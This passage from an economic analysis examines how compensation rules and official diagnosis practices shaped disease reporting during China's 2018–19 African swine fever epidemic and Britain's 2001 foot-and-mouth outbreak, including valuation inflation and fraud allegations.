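In September 2018 the finance and agriculture ministries set compensation at 1,200 yuan (about $175) for each pig culled because of African swine fever, compared with the usual 800 yuan. The central government paid only part of this, and its share varied by region. Caixin's *Lack of Recompense Could Leave Pig Farmers Struggling After Swine Fever* gives the share as 40 percent in eastern provinces and 60 percent in central ones. Guizhou's finance department and agriculture commission (2018) gave it as 80 percent in a notice applying the September rules to their western province.

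The table applies these shares to a cull of 1,000 pigs, which costs 1.2 million yuan. It groups provinces according to the agriculture and finance ministries' guidance on animal disease subsidies (2017).

| Region | Central government pays | Local governments pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 480,000 yuan | 720,000 yuan | Guangdong, Jiangsu, Liaoning, Shandong |
| Centre | 720,000 yuan | 480,000 yuan | Hebei, Henan, most of Hubei |
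| West | 960,000 yuan | 240,000 yuan | Guangxi, Guizhou, Sichuan |

Guizhou split the local share between province, prefecture and county in the ratio 4:3:3, so a county there would owe 72,000 yuan, or 6 percent of the total. Most counties could probably pay that for one farm, but not for all the farms affected once the disease had spread. According to Caixin's *How Secrecy and Loopholes Fueled China's Swine Fever Crisis* (2019), Bobai county in Guangxi had 262,000 pigs in 2016. If officials had culled them all, the local share of the compensation would have been about 63 million yuan.

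The state compensated owners for the pigs it culled, but not for pigs that had already died or left the farm, so each pig lost before the diagnosis saved local governments between 240 and 720 yuan. Like the Dutch rule on dead animals, this rule penalised farmers for waiting, but in China the officials who controlled the diagnosis also saved money by making farmers wait.

### From Shenyang to every province

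Officials announced the first case on 3 August 2018, in Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning province. In the first months, farmers' reports sometimes led to a quick response. Caixin's *How Deadly African Swine Fever Spread Across China* describes a Liaoning couple who reported their dying pigs in mid-October. Around the same time, officials confirmed five outbreaks in the couple's district within three days.

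On 11 September the agriculture ministry banned the transport of pigs out of affected provinces, according to the journal article *African swine fever*. Northern provinces raised more pigs than they ate and could no longer send the surplus south. Patton (2018) wrote in *China cracks down on African swine fever reporting* that prices in the north had slumped and that some people were moving and selling pigs illegally. If pigs sold for 3 yuan more per kilogram across a provincial border, a trader would gain 33,000 yuan by smuggling a lorryload of 100 pigs weighing 110 kilograms each.

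On 14 December the ministry ruled that only agriculture departments could release information on outbreaks and only laboratories approved by the local agriculture authorities could diagnose the disease, according to Caixin. Under the ministry's emergency plan of January 2019, when a farmer reported a case, the disease control centre for the county or a higher level decided whether it looked suspicious and, if so, sent samples to the provincial laboratory. A national laboratory confirmed the first case in each province, and the ministry published the result. A county could therefore prevent an outbreak from being confirmed by sending no samples.

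Under the plan, local governments also needed the ministry's permission to announce that they had ruled out an outbreak. When pigs died nearby, farmers therefore had little information except rumour.

A confirmed outbreak could affect a whole district. Patton (2019), in *Piles of pigs*, wrote that Chinese law required officials to cull every pig on an infected farm and within 3 kilometres of it. That circle covers about 28 square kilometres, so one farmer's report could lead officials to cull all the neighbours' herds and add them to the local government's bill. Patton was probably describing the older plan. The January plan that replaced it was milder, because officials would test the farms in this zone and cull only the herds that tested positive. Nobody could move pigs in or out of a further band 10 kilometres wide, though, and officials still closed the pig markets there. Together the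 two zones covered at least 530 square kilometres.

The disease reached 20 provinces and regions by late November 2018, 28 by March 2019 and all 31 on the mainland by the end of April.

### Farms that could not get a diagnosis

The best-documented case is a breeding farm with 20,000 pigs in Xushui, a district of Baoding in Hebei province. Its owner, Sun Dawu, told Patton that pigs began dying in growing numbers in early January 2019. Local officials took samples and said the tests were negative. As hundreds of pigs died each day, the company obtained its own test kit, which gave some positive results. Sun's staff again pressed the officials, who offered subsidies for farm buildings and other investments.

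On 22 February Sun published the details on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Two days later the ministry announced the outbreak, the first in Hebei. The company said it had alerted the local authorities about seven weeks earlier. More than 15,000 pigs had died by the time of the announcement, and the company had sold thousands more, which may have spread the disease. Sun, who said officials never explained the negative result, suggested that they might have sampled only live pigs.

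Reuters could not independently verify Sun's account. The district government said it had found discrepancies and was opening an investigation. But the announcement came only two days after Sun's post, which suggests that the laboratories had not delayed the diagnosis.

The delay also made the outbreak much cheaper for the local authorities. Culling all 20,000 pigs in early January would have cost 24 million yuan in compensation, and local governments in Hebei would have owed 9.6 million of it. By late February fewer than 5,000 pigs must have been left, so the local share would have been less than 2.4 million. This does not prove that officials delayed in order to save money. Their offer of subsidies suggests that they had other concerns too, since they apparently preferred spending on buildings to declaring an outbreak, although the building money may have come from another budget.

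Patton collected similar accounts from people at other companies, none of whom would be named:

- In northern China in 2018, local officials declined to test a farm at all.
- In Shandong, official tests came back negative although the pigs had strong symptoms and the company's own test was positive.
- In the north-east in November 2018, the authorities did nothing when disease hit a farm with 6,000 sows. A senior official at the company said the symptoms and lesions left no doubt that it was African swine fever.
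- A manager at a firm that supplied several large producers knew of eight big breeding farms with outbreaks, none of them officially reported.

Some of these accounts may describe the same farms. The supplier's eight cases are also weaker evidence about officials, because the companies may not have reported those cases. Large producers had their own reasons to keep quiet. Shares in the listed ones were at record prices because investors expected them to gain from a pork shortage, and the ministry had not announced an outbreak on any of their farms. Qin Yinglin, chairman of Muyuan, the second-largest producer, said that thorough testing would find the virus at every large company, but it was not yet known whether Muyuan had it.

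### Selling before the diagnosis

In the south, Caixin found farmers who had given up on getting a diagnosis and were selling their pigs. In Bobai, large numbers of pigs died in April 2019. Farmers called the local vets, who would not come to take blood and told them to bring their pigs to a treatment centre, which was too busy to cope. Officials did not organise a cull of the surviving pigs, and traders from as far away as Hunan and Shandong bought them at heavy discounts.

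The neighbouring province of Guizhou discovered the outbreak in Bobai, Guangxi. A Bobai farmer, Tan Bohui, had sold a batch of pigs to Guizhou traders around 16 May. The disease turned up in a slaughterhouse in Guiyang, the provincial capital, and officials traced it to Tan's farm. Guangxi's laboratory confirmed the infection there on 23 May. Officials then culled the remaining pigs in the infected area, but most farmers had none left. One farmer said they had no pigs to claim compensation for.

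The prices suggest that these farmers doubted they would be paid. Some sold pigs for less than 4 yuan per kilogram, or under 440 yuan for a 110-kilogram pig, when compensation was 1,200 yuan. Leaving aside delay and downtime, reporting would have been the better choice for any farmer who saw more than a 37 percent chance of payment. In Maoming, Guangdong, a feed seller said live pigs were selling for a couple of yuan per kilogram. At 2 yuan, even a 19 percent chance of compensation would have been worth more than the sale.

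A farmer who sold earlier, while the pigs looked healthy and the district had no reputation for disease, could get the full market price. The ministry estimated this at about 1,600 yuan, more than the state would pay even if payment was certain. The compensation rate therefore mattered most in the first days, and the chance of payment mattered more later. Farmers had no reason to stop selling at any stage without a diagnosis.

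Some people who tried to report disease gave up because officials discouraged them. The head of a farm in Zhaoqing, also in Guangdong, told Caixin that the farm had reported infections every day to vets and the local animal husbandry bureau. The bureau's head replied that there was no information about an epidemic in the district and that reports had to go up one level at a time. Officials also warned farmers that they could be arrested for spreading rumours of swine fever.

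Dealers at the border between Jiangsu and Shandong moved pigs at night from lorries with Jiangsu plates to lorries with Shandong plates and swapped the pigs' ear tags, which record where a pig comes from. Farmers said that local disease prevention workers, who earned 1,800 yuan a year, sold the tags illegally. An official in Zhaoqing told Caixin that local governments there issued health certificates even for pigs that might be infected. A pig with a certificate could leave the district, and another government would then have to deal with any infection.

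Some traders may have created panic to buy pigs cheaply. The ministry's rules on rewards for informants (November 2019) listed people who dumped dead pigs, spread rumours of an outbreak and then bought up local herds at very low prices. The rules do not show how common this was, but the secrecy must have made it easier, since local officials could not contradict a false rumour without permission.

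### The ministry's case

Agriculture ministry officials estimated that 1,200 yuan was about 75 percent of the average price of a pig and put the usual international range at 50 to 100 percent (Wang, 2019, *Agriculture ministry sets compensation for pigs killed due to virus*). The World Bank team also recommended 75 percent for countries with weak control of animal movements. The ministry called the payment a sufficient incentive to report and warned that it would pursue concealment under criminal law (Reuters, 2019, *China warns pig trade against African swine fever cover-ups*).

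The ministry also knew that officials were part of the problem. On 19 November 2018 it issued eight prohibitions for animal health staff, which banned them from concealing outbreaks, ignoring tips, skipping inspections and issuing false test reports. In a January 2019 question-and-answer statement, it told local governments to punish officials who failed to report an outbreak, but not those who had done their duty and still had an outbreak. The ministry was right to make this distinction, and presumably did so because local governments were punishing officials simply for having the disease in their area.

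The same statement reminded farmers that they would get no compensation if they reported late and the disease spread as a result. But a farmer whose calls have gone unanswered for weeks may appear not to have reported at all, and would need proof of having done so.

From November 2019 the ministry offered informants 3,000 to 10,000 yuan, or up to 30,000 for an exceptional contribution. It took calls directly, so informants could bypass the county. But the rules excluded animal health staff and anyone else with a legal duty to report, who were the people most likely to know that a county had refused to test a farm. Farm workers and neighbours could claim the reward, which may have made farmers who hid disease more likely to be caught.

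The ministry also sped up payment. Under the 2017 guidance, provinces claimed the central share once a year, in March. In July 2019 a vice-minister said that settlement was now twice a year (Ning 2019, *Battling African Swine Fever*). In September the finance ministry cut the period to three months (Wang 2019, *More financial aid for pig farmers, as swine fever lingers*). Faster payment helps only farmers with a diagnosis. For one who borrows at 15 percent a year, cutting the wait from a year to three months raises the present value of 1,200 yuan from about 1,040 yuan to 1,160.

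The vice-minister also said the government would pay nothing for outbreaks caused by feeding pigs kitchen scraps, which can contain infected pork. This exclusion punished a dangerous practice, but it left farmers who had used scraps with no financial reason to report the disease. According to Caixin, scraps had been a traditional feed, and local officials struggled to enforce the ban on them because nobody collected the waste centrally.

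### Official culls and missing pigs

Official figures show culling slowing down as the national herd shrank.

| Date | Confirmed outbreaks | Pigs culled | Herd compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | More than 60 | About 600,000 | |
| January 2019 | About 100 | 916,000 | |
| March 2019 | 112 | About 950,000 (Caixin's estimate) | Down 16.6 percent (February) |
| July 2019 | 143 | More than 1 million | Down 22.9 percent (May) |

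The total passed 900,000 within about five months of the first case, then took almost six more months to pass 1 million. The ministry confirmed 99 outbreaks in the last five months of 2018 and only 44 in the first half of 2019, and said the spread was slowing. Movement bans and better hygiene may have helped, but the fall in confirmed outbreaks also followed the December restrictions on diagnosis, and the herd kept shrinking. *Pig farmers pessimistic as China tries to talk down swine fever* (Roxburgh, 2019) reports that the herd was down by about 40 percent by October 2019 and cites a warning from Rabobank, a Dutch bank, that China could lose 200 million pigs.

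China had about 430 million pigs at the end of 2018, so a fall of 22.9 percent is nearly 100 million animals, or almost 100 for each one officially culled. Not all of them were concealed cases. Official culls exclude pigs that died before a team arrived. Many farmers sold healthy pigs early for fear of losing them, and those pigs went into the food supply. A Rabobank analyst expected farmers in the north to slaughter breeding herds because the movement bans had made pigs unprofitable. Others stopped restocking because they feared another outbreak or had no money. In Jincheng, in Shanxi province, a National Bureau of Statistics survey found that swine fever had driven a third of farmers out of the business. Each lost sow also means fewer piglets later, even on farms the virus never reached.

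Zhaoqing had 4.4 million pigs in 2018, according to Caixin, and a local official estimated that the herd had since shrunk by about 60 percent, or 2.6 million. The same official estimated that compensation was due for nearly 70,000 culled pigs and thought the true number of dead might be double that. Unless these estimates are badly wrong, most of the missing pigs had been sold or never replaced.

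The pattern of reports is better evidence of concealment. Dirk Pfeiffer, a veterinary epidemiologist in Hong Kong, told Patton that the confirmed outbreaks were scattered almost at random, whereas outbreaks of an infectious disease normally cluster. Pfeiffer and others also pointed to how often Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia found the virus in pork products from China. In Shandong, the herd fell by 23 percent in a year with one confirmed outbreak.

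The Pig Site's *Pig farmers in Henan compensated 1.76 billion yuan for swine fever losses* (2020) reports that about 467,000 farmers in the province shared this sum for losses in 2019, an average of about 3,800 yuan each. It does not mention culling, and the money probably came mostly from insurance or general aid, so the payments are poor evidence that Henan paid for its culls. At 1,200 yuan per cull, the sum would mean that Henan alone culled nearly 1.5 million pigs, far more than the national total that the ministry gave in July 2019. The central government would also have owed 60 percent of the money, or 1.06 billion yuan, but by September 2019 it had set aside only 1.342 billion for controlling swine fever in the whole country, according to CCTV Finance (2019).

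The central government's 1.342 billion yuan was more than the total compensation for a million culled pigs. But it would have covered little of the compensation if officials had confirmed many more cases. Culling a tenth of the pigs missing by May 2019 would have required nearly 12 billion yuan.

### Why officials did not confirm cases

Several people with knowledge of local budgets blamed underreporting on the cost to local governments. A senior official at a large pig producer told Patton that the chance to avoid paying compensation could discourage poor counties from reporting disease. A county official in Liaoning said that fighting the disease risked bankrupting the county. The Zhaoqing official told Caixin that local governments ignored outbreaks because they could not afford the compensation they would owe.

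Local funding cannot be the whole explanation, though. The central government paid 80 percent in Guangxi and 40 percent in Guangdong, yet farmers in both met the same refusals. Shandong confirmed only one case even though it is a wealthy province. Counties also had to pay for disinfection, checkpoints and inspections, and would still have had to if the central government had funded compensation in full.

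Caixin found that some officials also hid outbreaks because they feared punishment for having them. The central government had ordered them to "resolutely prevent more occurrences of the epidemic". This fear would explain the behaviour of rich areas better than a shortage of money does. It also fits the offer of building subsidies to Sun, which cost money but kept the district's record clean. The ministry tried to remove the fear with its statement of January 2019, but the concealment in Guangxi came months later.

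The prospect of closure discouraged both farmers and officials from reporting outbreaks. Under the January plan, a farm could restock fully after about two and a half months at the earliest, including 45 days in which a few test animals had to stay healthy. In practice, a farm could stay closed far longer. When Roxburgh visited Sun eight months after the outbreak, the new herd was healthy but the farm was still sealed. Sun could not sell the pigs for meat until at least the second half of 2020. For local officials, a confirmed outbreak meant that markets closed and pig sales from the surrounding area stopped.

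The January plan used shorter closures to encourage slaughterhouses, but not farms, to report the disease. A slaughterhouse that found the disease itself and reported it could apply to reopen 48 hours after passing its post-disinfection tests, while one where officials found the disease had to wait 15 days.

The compensation rate seems to have mattered less, at least for ordinary fattening pigs in the spring of 2019, when farmers were selling pigs for a third of that amount. The rate was a more serious problem for breeding herds. A farmer in Liaoning told Caixin, "I don't want subsidies," explaining that breeding and raising a pig took two to three years. Compensation also covered less of a pig's value as pigs became scarce. By October 2019 pork prices had risen by at least half. If live pig prices rose as much, 1,200 yuan had fallen from 75 percent of a pig's market value to about 50 percent.

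Interviews alone cannot separate the effect of budgets from that of politics, because both led officials to leave infected herds unconfirmed. The funding rules would allow a better test. Enshi prefecture counts as western, so the central government pays 80 percent of compensation there but 60 percent in the rest of Hubei province. Xiangxi prefecture in Hunan has the same advantage over its neighbours. Under the 2017 guidance, the central government paid all compensation on farms run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that administers large parts of Xinjiang. If local funding was the main cause, officials in these places should have confirmed a larger share of infected herds than officials nearby.

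That test needs data on infected farms that were never diagnosed, which the published farm surveys do not include. Ma and Zhang surveyed villages in Hubei and Hunan, but their main subject was not how officials responded to reports.

### Changes to the rules up to 2026

The headline rate is still 1,200 yuan per pig. Guangde's agriculture bureau (2025), in Anhui province, still listed it, and Guizhou's 2018 notice was still in the province's list of subsidies for 2026. But 1,200 yuan was always a national average that local governments could adjust for size and breed, and some have turned it into a maximum. Chongqing's agriculture commission and finance bureau (2025) pay 1,200 yuan for a pig of at least 90 kilograms, 800 for one of 65 to 90, 500 for one of 30 to 65 and 200 for a piglet. The owner of 1,000 pigs split equally among these groups would receive 675,000 yuan, compared with 1.2 million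 at the flat rate. Owners receive no more for a pregnant sow than for a fattened pig, so the Liaoning breeder's objection still applies.

The 2020 edition of the emergency plan changed the rules for pigs found infected on the road. If the pigs had valid health certificates, the place that discovered them paid for handling the outbreak. The place they came from paid the compensation, and the outbreak counted against it. Officials along the route therefore had less to lose by reporting infected pigs, and counties had a new reason not to certify doubtful ones.

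Later rules made it easier to pay farmers without declaring an outbreak. A draft of the plan's fifth edition (2021) acknowledged that the virus had become established in China and set out separate procedures for farms that tested positive during routine monitoring. Chongqing now compensates owners both in declared outbreaks and after positive monitoring tests. Officials have less reason to fear a positive test if they do not have to declare a public outbreak. Farmers still need an official test to be paid.

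Chongqing also requires its counties to pay farmers the full amount first and then reclaim the other 80 percent, which they can do only once a year. Farmers get their money sooner, but a county that confirms the disease in 1,000 full-grown pigs has to find 1.2 million yuan, five times its own share, and may wait a year or more to get the rest back. This gives poor counties another reason to delay testing.

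## Payment at or above market value: foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2001

British farmers in 2001 had far less reason than Chinese pig farmers to doubt that the state would pay. The Animal Health Act 1981 entitled the owner of an infected animal to its value just before it caught the disease, and the owner of an exposed animal to its value just before slaughter. The national government paid, state vets made the diagnosis, and many farmers received well over market value. Yet foot-and-mouth disease went unreported on the first infected farm. At least 57 farms already had the virus when the government confirmed the first case on 20 February, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a study by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The epidemic lasted until the end of September and reached 2,026 premises. Officials culled 4.2 million animals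 to control it.

### The index farm at Heddon-on-the-Wall

The index farm was Burnside Farm at Heddon-on-the-Wall in Northumberland, where Bobby Waugh fattened pigs on waste food from restaurants, hotels and schools. The law allowed this only if the food had first been heated enough to kill viruses. In Defra's *Origin of the UK Foot and Mouth Disease epidemic in 2001* (2002), the government's chief vet concluded that the pigs had most likely eaten infected meat in food that had not been properly treated.

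When specialists examined the pigs on 24 February, the oldest blisters were about 12 days old, so the disease was certainly on the farm by 12 February. It takes 2 to 14 days to incubate, so those pigs were infected on 26 January at the earliest. The virus may have arrived even earlier, in other pigs that the farm had since sent to slaughter.

Nobody at Burnside reported the disease. On 19 February a vet at an abattoir in Essex, at the other end of England, noticed blisters on the feet of lame sows from other farms. Officials traced the abattoir's suppliers, reached Burnside on 22 February and confirmed the disease there the next day.

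On 30 May 2002 a judge convicted Waugh on nine charges, according to Farmers Weekly's *Guilty verdict* (2002). Five were for failing to notify the authorities, and the others included cruelty and feeding unprocessed waste. Herbert (2002) reported in *Pig farmer is tagged for failure to report foot-and-mouth* that Waugh received a three-month night curfew and a 15-year ban on keeping farm animals, and was ordered to pay £10,000 towards the prosecution's costs. The judge stressed that Waugh was not on trial for causing the epidemic.

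Full compensation gave an owner in Waugh's position little reason to report, because a pig that passed inspection brought its full price at the abattoir too. Burnside sent pigs there on 8 and 15 February, and nobody noticed the disease in either batch. Pigs usually recover quickly once the blisters burst, so even animals that have been visibly ill can later pass as healthy. In the reporting condition, the salvage value S then equals the market value V. If compensation is full, certain and immediate, the condition reduces to

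q·(V + F) ≥ D

Reporting an infection pays only if the expected cost of being discovered hiding it is at least as high as the cost of the extra time the farm stands empty. If 500 pigs are worth £60 each, the fine is £5,000 and officials discover one hidden infection in ten, the expected cost of discovery is £3,500, a tenth of the combined £35,000. An owner who expects to lose more than £3,500 from the extra downtime is financially better off continuing to sell.

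Waugh also had an offence to hide. A report would have brought vets to a farm with unprocessed waste in its bins and cutlery in its troughs. The Independent's *Farmer found guilty of failing to report foot-and-mouth* quotes Waugh as telling the court that the pigs were "any old rubbish to fatten up". At any plausible rate, compensation for such cheap pigs could hardly have made up for a likely prosecution and the loss of the business, though nothing in the trial reports shows that Waugh made this calculation.

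### Failure to notice and failure to tell

Compensation cannot encourage an owner to report a disease the owner has not recognised. Waugh maintained that he had not recognised the disease at Burnside. The prosecution replied that a farmer with 40 years' experience "must have known", The Independent reported during the trial.

The condition of the pigs supports the prosecution's case. By 24 February, about 90 percent of the 527 animals had blisters or other signs of foot-and-mouth disease. Many were lame, and some huddled together and would not get up. Waugh had also received a letter from the agriculture ministry in 1998 warning farmers who fed waste food to their animals that the food could cause the disease.

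But the signs varied between sheds, and in one of them the visiting vet found few obvious blisters and no pigs that seemed particularly lame or unwell. Britain had not had a case for 20 years, and the trial revealed that some of the ministry's vets in the north did not know the symptoms well. At another pig farm, in Essex, a stockman had grown worried about increasing lameness, but officials discovered the disease only when they visited to trace the abattoir's contacts. Waugh may therefore have missed the disease in its first days. It is much less likely that the pigs still looked healthy by the third week of February, and the judge evidently did not believe that they did.

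A neighbouring farm shows more clearly the difference between failing to recognise the disease and failing to report it. The wind carried the virus about five kilometres from Burnside to Prestwick Hall Farm, which kept cattle and sheep. Its owner treated a group of lame ewes on 6, 10 and 12 February for what looked like scald, a common foot infection. Vets later found healing blisters on five of the 11 ewes left from that group, and all 11 had antibodies to the virus. The owner reported suspected foot-and-mouth disease when the farm's cattle fell ill with far more obvious signs. By then the outbreak was national news, which made the disease easier to recognise and failing to report it riskier, but the compensation rules were the same as when the owner missed the disease in the sheep.

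Publicity before an outbreak can help too. In 1981 the ministry knew that the virus might blow across the Channel from Brittany and warned farmers to look out for it. A cattle farmer on the Isle of Wight reported promptly, and the disease did not spread beyond that farm.

### Sheep dealers and the lost week

On 13 February, while the disease was still unreported, 16 sheep from Prestwick Hall went to Hexham market. Two dealers bought most of them, and two days later one of the dealers took ten, along with 174 other sheep, to Longtown market in Cumbria. At least 24,500 sheep passed through Longtown between 14 and 23 February. By 23 February, animals leaving the market had directly infected at least 71 premises, 20 of which belonged to sheep dealers. The disease reached Devon and eastern Cornwall only because of one Devon dealer's purchases at Longtown.

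A few days' earlier warning would have made a great difference. When vets suspected the disease at the Essex abattoir, they immediately banned livestock movements within eight kilometres. A similar ban around Burnside on 12 February would have covered Prestwick Hall and kept its sheep from the Hexham sale. A ban on 14 February would have come too late for that sale, though tracing might still have stopped the ten sheep from reaching Longtown. The government also lost time by not banning movements nationally until 23 February. The virus spread to another 62 premises in the three days after the first confirmation.

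Officials had trouble finding out where the sheep had gone. Longtown's records listed 181 buyers, but some resold their animals immediately after the formal sale and dealers then traded among themselves. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), the report of the independent Lessons to be Learned Inquiry commissioned by the government, noted that nobody had collected data on the extent of dealing. The ministry first estimated that farmers and dealers had moved one million sheep in February, then two million. Trade was heavy partly because a European subsidy encouraged farmers to have their full quota of sheep in place for inspections in February and March.

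A dealer who disclosed disease at that time of year risked losing the busy season. Like a poultry trader, the dealer could be compensated for culled animals but not for lost trade. A dealer with £8,000 of sheep who normally made £1,200 a week would lose £8,400 in trade over a seven-week standstill, more than the sheep were worth. Disclosure would also lead officials to every customer who had recently bought from the dealer.

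There is no evidence that the dealers who spread the virus before 19 February knew their animals were infected. Most infected sheep showed slight signs or none, and a dealer might own them for only a day. The outbreak is therefore a poor test of whether compensation could have persuaded dealers to report, but it shows how far infected animals can travel before anyone suspects disease.

### How valuations rose

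The 1981 Act did not define "value". The ministry took it to mean market value, but the national ban of 23 February closed the markets, so valuers had no current prices, especially for breeding stock. Many expected culling to make animals scarce and prices to rise when the markets reopened, so they raised their valuations. The ministry thought that some had used the probable cost of restocking, although the law based compensation on the animal's value before infection or slaughter.

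The way the ministry hired valuers also pushed values up. The ministry let farmers choose a valuer from local lists, partly so that they would cooperate with a quick cull. Farmers heard what their neighbours had received, and some shopped around for the most generous valuer. The valuers' professional body called this "corrosive".

Valuers earned 1 percent of the value they set, with a minimum of £500 and a maximum of £1,500 a day. A valuer who assessed £50,000 to £150,000 of stock in a day therefore earned another £100 for every £10,000 added to the total. Above £150,000, the maximum removed this incentive, but it applied in only about 17 percent of cases. The ministry did not believe that abuse was widespread. After the epidemic of 1967–68, an official inquiry had recommended appointing senior valuers to check the others' work, but the ministry appointed none until July 2001.

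On 22 March the government introduced standard rates to speed up the cull, because it thought valuations were delaying slaughter. A farmer could accept a fixed sum for each kind of animal or ask for a valuer. To make the offer attractive, the ministry set the rates within the top quarter of market prices before the outbreak. They ran from £150 to £1,100 for cattle, £32 to £150 for sheep and £18 to £520 for pigs. The ministry expected at least 70 percent of farmers to accept, but only 4 percent used the rates.

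The rates instead became a minimum, because farmers could take the standard sum for their poor and average animals and have the better ones valued separately. Suppose half a herd is worth £600 a head and half £1,400, and the standard rate is £1,000. A farmer who takes the standard rate for the first half and a valuation for the second receives an average of £1,200 a head, which is 20 percent more than the herd's average value of £1,000, even if every valuation is honest.

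The National Audit Office published average values for each week of the epidemic:

| Period in 2001 | Average value of cattle | Average value of sheep |
|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | About £500 | About £100 |
| Peak | About £1,500 (May) | About £300 (July) |
| September | About £1,200 | Below the July peak |

The standard rates can't explain the whole increase. The average for cattle was already £905 when the rates came in, and it reached £1,300 in July. The averages also depended on which animals officials culled, so a week with many dairy cows would have a higher average than one with many young beef cattle. Valuers included newborn lambs in the value of their mothers, so lambing must account for some of the spring rise in sheep values. But the ministry concluded that the rates might be raising valuations, and withdrew them on 30 July.

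Rising values were unfair to farmers who lost their animals early. By April 2002 the ministry had received 1,430 complaints and disputes about valuations, mostly from farmers who said that neighbours had received more for similar animals or that the standard rates should apply from the start of the outbreak. With a slower disease, owners would also have gained by delaying their reports. If the average valuation of identical cattle had risen by £100 a week, the owner of 100 infected cattle would have received £10,000 more by reporting a week later.

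Compensation for animals and for contaminated materials such as straw came to about £1.16 billion. Payments to individual farmers ranged from £20 to more than £4 million and averaged about £125,000. Of the roughly 6,800 recipients, 59 received at least £1 million and almost two-thirds received less than £100,000.

### The welfare disposal scheme

The movement ban trapped healthy animals too. Pig farms filled with new piglets, and some sheep could not leave winter grazing that had run out. On 22 March the government introduced the Livestock Welfare (Disposal) Scheme, which paid farmers to have such animals slaughtered. These payments were separate from compensation, and the law did not tie them to the animals' value.

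The first rates were up to 90 percent of the generous standard rates, from £22 for a non-breeding ewe to £900 for a breeding cow, and the government also paid for transport. Many observers thought this was more than the animals would have fetched in a working market. A farmer with enough grass and feed could therefore do better by giving up healthy stock than by keeping it until the markets reopened. In early April, officials at the government's emergency committee noted that the payments gave farmers an incentive to let their animals become welfare cases.

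Farmers registered more than a million animals in the first two weeks, although many of the early applications were duplicates. The agency running the scheme could not cope, and some animals that were suffering waited up to six weeks. Others died while waiting, and their farmers received nothing for them. A private vet had to support each application, but some may have done so by telephone without seeing the animals.

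Demand fell as the government eased the movement restrictions and reduced the rates. In July it cut the payment for a breeding cow over four years old to £350 and closed the original scheme. Its replacement accepted no more than 30 percent of the animals on a farm. Altogether the government paid farmers £205 million for two million animals and spent another £164 million, or about £82 an animal, on running costs.

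The scheme probably had little direct effect on disease reports, because a government vet was supposed to inspect the animals before slaughter. But it gave owners of healthy stock a guaranteed buyer when the ordinary market had closed, and they responded quickly to a price that was too high.

### The European Commission's reimbursement

The European Union normally repaid member states 60 percent of eligible spending on an outbreak. Britain claimed about £960 million for compensation and other costs such as disinfection. The Commission examined a sample of high-value compensation claims and other evidence of the animals' value. It concluded that British farmers had received two to three times market value on average, according to the National Audit Office's *Foot and Mouth Disease* (2005). The Commission first offered £230 million and, after negotiations, paid about £350 million. The British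 government accepted that its system had been flawed but thought the Commission had overstated the problem.

Some of the shortfall arose because the Commission rejected 80 percent of a £209 million claim for cleaning and disinfecting farms. If that claim was part of the £960 million, the Commission paid about £310 million of the remaining £750 million, or 41 percent. Most of that £750 million was compensation, so the settlement is roughly consistent with payment at a little over twice market value. However, the negotiated total is weaker evidence than a full revaluation would be, and a sample of expensive claims could easily exaggerate the average.

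Britain changed how it hired valuers after 2001. It drew up a list of 280 approved valuers, to be paid by the hour, and appointed monitors to check their work. In October 2003 it also proposed standard rates based on average prices before an outbreak. Under the proposal, owners of more valuable animals could have them valued in advance at their own expense. This system would have prevented the guesses about future prices and the disputes over each herd that delayed the cull.

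### What the extra money bought

Most owners apparently reported the disease once the epidemic was public. The ministry's database recorded the date of the owner's report for all but 95 of more than 1,800 infected premises. This figure is only a rough guide, because the database contained many errors and dated the slaughter before the report for 56 premises.

Even if it is right, the high payments were probably not the main reason farmers reported. New cases peaked at the end of March, well before average cattle values peaked in May. As in Indonesia, movement restrictions had made infected animals hard to sell, and vets were inspecting farms around every outbreak, so a much lower payment might have been enough. Farmers reported even though some waited six to eight weeks for their money, perhaps because few doubted it would come.

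Many farmers resisted the slaughter of apparently healthy animals next to infected farms, despite generous payment. The ministry also attributed local spread to poor biosecurity on some farms, but no comparison shows whether high compensation had made their owners less careful.

### Allegations of fraud and deliberate infection

Payment above market value raised the suspicion that some farmers wanted their animals to catch the disease. According to The Independent, The Times reported on 10 April 2001 that the prime minister, Tony Blair, had heard that farmers might be infecting their stock to claim compensation. A later newspaper investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, claimed to have the first hard evidence that people were offering farmers diseased sheep. The World Socialist Web Site (2001) repeated one Welsh farmer's account of being offered an infected sheep for £2,000, and wrote that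 a sheep worth £10 at market could bring £90 in compensation. At those prices, the farmer would gain £80 per sheep and recover the £2,000 once officials had culled 25, though the farm would then be empty and the farmer would have to restock.

Others made the same suggestion more cautiously. The Labour peer Lord Haskins said that farmers whose animals had caught the disease had done best financially, because those under movement restrictions received nothing. Asked whether some farmers had acted on this, he replied, "You say that, I can't," according to Leatherbiz's *UK government accused of foot and mouth disease ‘cover-up’*. In Cumbria, one National Farmers' Union spokeswoman conceded that there might have been "one or two" cases, while a colleague said that there had never been any evidence, according to Farmers Weekly's *Cull soldier alleges cash scam*.

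Investigators did not prove any case of deliberate infection. By May 2002 the ministry's investigation branch had received four specific allegations, three of which rested on hearsay. In the fourth, investigators sent lawyers a file on a farmer who had allegedly infected recently bought animals, but the lawyers found too little evidence to prosecute. Such a case would be very hard to prove, since the virus was spreading naturally nearby and officials had destroyed the animals. A few farmers may therefore have infected their animals deliberately, but nothing suggests that this had much effect on the epidemic.

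Investigators had slightly more success with inflated claims. By May 2002, one of eight allegations about false compensation claims had led to a prosecution, which concerned £3,652 for bales of straw. Four were still under investigation, including one alleging collusion between a farmer and valuers and one about animals' pedigrees. The agency running the welfare scheme received 124 allegations and had taken action in three cases, the largest involving £59,373 for sheep that had not been slaughtered under the scheme.

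Farmers' leaders objected to the suspicion. In Farmers Weekly's *Foot-and-mouth* (2001), Ben Gill, president of the National Farmers' Union, said that some of the animals came from pedigree bloodlines built up over generations and were worth tens of thousands of pounds each, and that independent valuers had set the sums. The highest payments included £48,000 for a Limousin bull and £50,000 for a Swaledale ram. The ministry asked more than 150 valuers to justify high figures, but by April 2002 it had not reduced any valuations.

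Gill's reply is a fair defence of individual farmers, who had no duty to argue for a lower payment. It is less convincing as a defence of the valuation system, because the farmer usually chose the "independent" valuer, who often earned more by setting a higher value. The valuers' professional body told the ministry in June 2001 that a minority of valuations were "well above what was proper". Valuations could therefore rise far above market value without fraud by farmers.

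## Encouraging reports without rewarding carelessness

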